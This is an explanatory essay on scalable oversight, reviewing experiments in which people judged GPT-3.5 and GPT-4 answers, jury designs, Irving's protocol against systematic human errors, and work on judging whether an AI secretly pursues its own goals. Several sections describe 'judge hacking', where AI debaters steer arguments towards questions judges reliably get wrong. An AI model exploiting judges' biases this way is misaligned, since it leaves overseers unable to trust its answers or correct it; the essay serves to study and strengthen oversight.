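### Questions that almost nobody can answer

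Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which prior knowledge would help very little. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 people answered one two-choice question on each subject. They could consult GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, for as long as they liked, and spent about seven minutes on each question. The researchers told them that the model was usually right, and chose the questions so that its answer was right on exactly three of each person's four.

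Half the participants also read two arguments written by a model, one for each answer. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who did not see the arguments. Accepting the model's answer every time would have scored 75%. Only the group without the arguments did significantly worse than that. However, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved from before the conversation to after it.

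People lost more correct answers by doubting the model than they gained. In the published counts, the model was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions, and people got 72 of those right. But their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they got about 100 questions wrong that the model got right.

Only some of the 72 successes came from good questioning. In the extended version of *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues report that in 20 cases the model supported the right answer during the conversation. In another 12, people had apparently selected the wrong button, already knew the answer, consulted an outside source or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, people got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer from several of its replies. Some laypeople can therefore find a model's mistakes by questioning it, but in this study they didn't do so often enough to make up for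 their false alarms.

In an unplanned, exploratory analysis, reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong. People who read the arguments also moved less towards the model's answer overall, and showed no clear sign of being better at telling when to trust it. Their stated probabilities were slightly worse (an average Brier penalty of 0.376, compared with 0.329). The arguments may have acted mostly as a general warning against trusting the model, which helps when the model is wrong but not when it is right.

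### Twenty minutes of research

In the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and access to outside sources. They recruited 106 freelancers in Britain who had already completed a short version of the task. Over several weeks, each person answered 48 questions on similar subjects. Experts had written or adapted the questions so that searching for their exact wording would not reveal the answers.

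For each question, participants stated a probability, read an answer from GPT-4 and revised their probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. They knew the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them also received six research questions from GPT-4, meant to help them test its answer.

People who received this guidance were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so about 1,700 hours of research produced no gain over accepting every answer. The guidance made people significantly less accurate among the first 67 participants, but there was no such effect among the other 39.

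The research made people more confident in the model's answer, even when that answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they noticed some signs of error. The guidance reduced the rise in confidence for right answers but not for wrong ones, which is the opposite of its purpose.

Many participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. One wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." How much such a search should reassure someone depends on how likely it was to expose a mistake. Let *d* be the chance that research would reveal a wrong answer, and suppose that it never casts doubt on a right one. If the model is right 75% of the time, the probability that it is right after a search that finds no contradiction is

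0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25(1 − *d*))

The probability rises to 94% if *d* is 80%, but only to 77% if *d* is 10%, in which case the search provides almost no evidence. For laypeople researching surgery or contract law, *d* is probably closer to 10%. Domain experts judged that, on average, only 39% of GPT-4's research questions would help a layperson find the right answer when GPT-4 was wrong.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. That is a plausible reading of participants' explanations, but the rise alone doesn't prove it, because even an unbiased person should become slightly more confident after a search that finds no contradiction, including when the answer is wrong. The bias lies in becoming much more confident than the search justifies.

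The results also suggest that replacing individual judges would not have helped much, because how well someone did on a question depended more on the question than on who was answering. In the researchers' statistical model, the log-odds that people gave to the right answer varied about three times as much between questions as between people (standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.29).

Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to the simple kinds of help they tested and to questions with two possible answers. They did not test debates with several turns, and they say expert judges or easier questions might produce less bias. They think the results are only weak evidence about whether scalable oversight can work in general. But they knew of no published test in which any method with human judges had beaten open consultancy with a leading model.

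### Helping judges resist a shared bias

Judges cannot defer to the model if they don't know which answer it chose. In a debate, organisers can easily hide this by presenting two answers without labelling them. Hiding it is harder in a claim tree, because the root claim is the model's own. Organisers could mix in trees that argue for the opposite claim, so that judges cannot assume that the claim they are checking is the model's answer.

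Recchia and colleagues warn that hiding a model's answer from judges may not be enough. Someone checking whether a powerful model is telling the truth about its own goals can guess what it will say, and may already trust it because of its record on other subjects. The researchers therefore recommend trying methods on judges who already lean towards the model. Experimenters could create this bias by showing judges the model's answer first.

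Judges can also share biases unrelated to trust in a model. When Liu and colleagues held debates about detective stories, changing how one side presented its case moved verdicts towards that side by about nine percentage points, although the evidence in the story stayed the same. The researchers suggest checklists that make judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before deciding. Judges who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This doesn't show that telling people to look for such evidence would help, since better judges may do so anyway.

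Liu and colleagues also point out that checklists have made court decisions more consistent. But more consistent decisions are not necessarily more accurate. A checklist that leaves out sarcasm could make judges agree more closely on the wrong reading of the ferry letter. Organisers should therefore test a checklist on claims with known answers, including some that most people get wrong.

### Juries with different blind spots

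In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, considers debaters who can steer an argument towards questions that the judge reliably gets wrong. He proposes a jury of human judges as a partial remedy. A jury helps when the jurors' errors are relatively unrelated, but when jurors share a bias, combining their votes can make the errors worse.

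To see why, suppose three judges each have a blind spot covering 10% of all questions, where they are always wrong, and are right about everything else. If all three have the same blind spot, their majority is wrong on 10% of questions. If the blind spots are unrelated, the majority is wrong only where at least two overlap:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

If no two blind spots overlap, the majority is always right.

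This calculation assumes that questions are chosen at random. An expert who can choose the question needs to find only one in the remaining 2.8%. In factored evaluation, experts write the subclaims and pick the quotations, so they have some of this power. A diverse jury leaves them fewer weaknesses to exploit, but they may still find one even if the jury's average error rate is low.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata developed the theory in a June 2026 paper, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*. "Judge hacking" means winning by exploiting the judge's biases instead of by being right. Carro and colleagues relate their own trial to four questions about juries from that paper: whether to weight votes by confidence, how much diversity matters, whether jurors should discuss the case, and whether to mix people with AI judges.

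Their clearest result on diversity is that mixing models and personas made outvoted AI judges more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one. In mixed panels of seven, outvoted judges gave up wrong answers 28% of the time and right ones 11% of the time. In panels of seven copies of one model, the figures were 9% and 17%. The researchers varied models and personas together, so it is unclear which mattered. They also didn't test simple voting in mixed panels, and their debaters argued for fixed claims instead of searching for ones that would fool the panel.

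Organisers also have to find out which judges make different mistakes. *SLMJury* notes that choosing the best combination of models would require knowing which items each one gets wrong, which nobody knows in ordinary use. The same is true of people. Differences in age, profession or political opinion may be a reasonable first guide, but two judges who differ in all three might still misread the same sarcastic sentence.

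### Letting the opponent overrule some answers

Juries are meant to reduce the number of shared errors. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, has proposed a way to tolerate the errors that remain. He was responding to a problem raised in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how developers might use debate to argue that an AI system is safe. That argument is weak if people consistently give wrong answers to some of the questions that debates depend on.

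To avoid a systematic error, a method has to ask a different question or reach its conclusion without relying on the answer that judges get wrong. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share *ε* of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. He hopes that organisers who do know where some errors lie can deal with those separately.

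In his protocol, Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a share *ε* of all questions. Whenever the debate relies on a person's answer to a marked question, Bob can replace that answer with anything he likes. If Alice and Bob have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive errors in any share of the answers up to *ε*.

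Suppose Alice claims that most of the 40,000 letters to the council ask for the ferry back. If *ε* is 1% of the letters, Bob can change how 400 of them are read.

- If 25,000 writers want the ferry and people read the letters correctly, Bob can reduce the count only to 24,600. Alice wins.
- If 19,800 writers want it, but people misread 300 sarcastic letters as asking for it, the count is 20,100. Bob corrects those 300 readings, and Alice's false claim fails.
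- If 20,300 writers want it and people read every letter correctly, Bob can still change 400 correct readings and reduce the count to 19,900. Alice loses even though she is right.

This works even if Bob is dishonest. If people's errors fall within his allowance, he can always defeat a false claim by correcting them. But Alice also loses when a true claim depends on a narrow margin or on one crucial answer, as every claim tree does under the weakest-link rule.

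### What counts as a small share of errors

The share *ε* means little until someone specifies which questions it is a share of. Suppose the organisers count all the texts that people ordinarily read, say ten million. Bob's 1% is then 100,000 texts, which is enough to overrule every reading of the 40,000 letters, so Alice could never win.

Wei Dai raised this kind of objection in a comment on Irving's post. He imagined replacing the human with a source that always answers correctly whether a computer program ever stops running. The answers relevant to any one program are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob could overrule all of them. Alice would then lose unless she could prove her answer without that source. This depends on Bob choosing his rule after he knows the main question. Wei Dai assumed that he does, but asked Irving to confirm it. Irving's reply did not address this part.

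Counting ordinary questions can also make the method unsafe. Irving points out that trained debaters might steer towards strange questions, most of which people get wrong. A person who is right about 99% of ordinary questions could then be wrong about most of the questions in a debate. Organisers could instead count the questions that trained debaters produce, which they can observe. But they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of these correctly, which is harder to believe when the questions are strange.

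Wei Dai also asked how anyone could choose *ε* when many questions have no known answers to check against. Irving replied that, on some questions, a team with more time and expertise could give more accurate answers for comparison. About 300 random checks without a mistake would support an error rate below 1%, provided that the team was right and the checks came from the same kinds of questions as the debates. Otherwise, he said, developers could raise *ε* until the system stopped making useful progress, then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that this option "isn't amazing". It bases *ε* on how much caution still allows useful progress, so people's real error rate could still be higher than *ε*.

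Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, wanted a more detailed theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or working beyond their ability, and these mistakes may be fairly random, whereas manipulation produces mistakes in a particular direction. He suggested having AI systems study these patterns and correct for them, but acknowledged that the systems would already have to be trustworthy enough to make an honest attempt. This could complement Irving's protocol, since removing predictable errors first would leave fewer for Bob's allowance to cover.

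Bob's rule would also be far too large to write down, because it has to cover every question that might come up. Irving proposed asking a saved copy of Bob whether to overrule each answer, and testing the copy on random questions to check that it doesn't overrule too many. But the copy would need to have thought through a great deal in advance. Irving did not know how to avoid this, or how well the guarantee would hold for debaters with limited abilities.

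### Steps that remain matters of judgment

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that it will often be impossible to avoid shared errors by splitting a claim into steps that anyone can judge correctly. The paper is about using AI systems to do safety research, especially tasks that have no clear test of success and that people consistently misjudge.

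One such task is estimating whether a new AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals. Part of the work is deciding how much an experiment on a different, deliberately flawed model reveals about the new system. This question is smaller, but it still requires judgment, and experts may disagree. Bowkis and colleagues point out that current methods assume a single person can judge each part correctly. Judges working on the film-review trees had the same difficulty when deciding whether a critic's sympathy for a character amounted to recommending the film.

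Experts can also agree and be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether. Experiments and new theories eventually corrected them, but an overseer deciding whether to release an AI system may not be able to wait that long. Training a model to win human approval can make the problem worse, because the mistakes that remain are the ones human reviewers tend to miss.

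Bowkis and colleagues say splitting is still useful as long as people can judge each part more reliably than the whole. They leave open how often this is true of safety research. Under the weakest-link rule, however, the parts have to be easier by a large enough margin. Suppose one judge, assessing whole claims, would correctly judge 70% of the true ones and 70% of the false ones. The table shows what happens if organisers split each claim into four steps with one judge per step, assuming that a false claim has exactly one unsound step and that errors are independent.

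| Method | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy if half the claims are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole claim, judge right 70% of the time | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Four steps, judges right 80% of the time | 41% | 10% | 65% |
| Four steps, judges right 90% of the time | 66% | 7% | 79% |

Splitting reduces the number of false claims accepted in both cases, which may be enough for an overseer who is mainly worried about false positives. But when judges are right about only 80% of the steps, the method rejects so many true claims that overall accuracy falls. If the remaining errors are slips, assigning several judges to each step can raise accuracy on the steps to 90%. If most people make the same errors, the organisers need to make the step clearer, provide better evidence or find judges who see the matter differently.

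The parts may also be uncertain for the same reason, even if people judge each one correctly. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten research papers that each suggest a new AI system is safe. If all ten rely on the same unproven theory of how AI systems behave, they provide much less reassurance than ten independent findings would. A judge who sees only one paper cannot notice the overlap, so someone has to compare all ten. An AI system could reduce that work by selecting a few key papers, but the overseer would then have to trust the system's choice.
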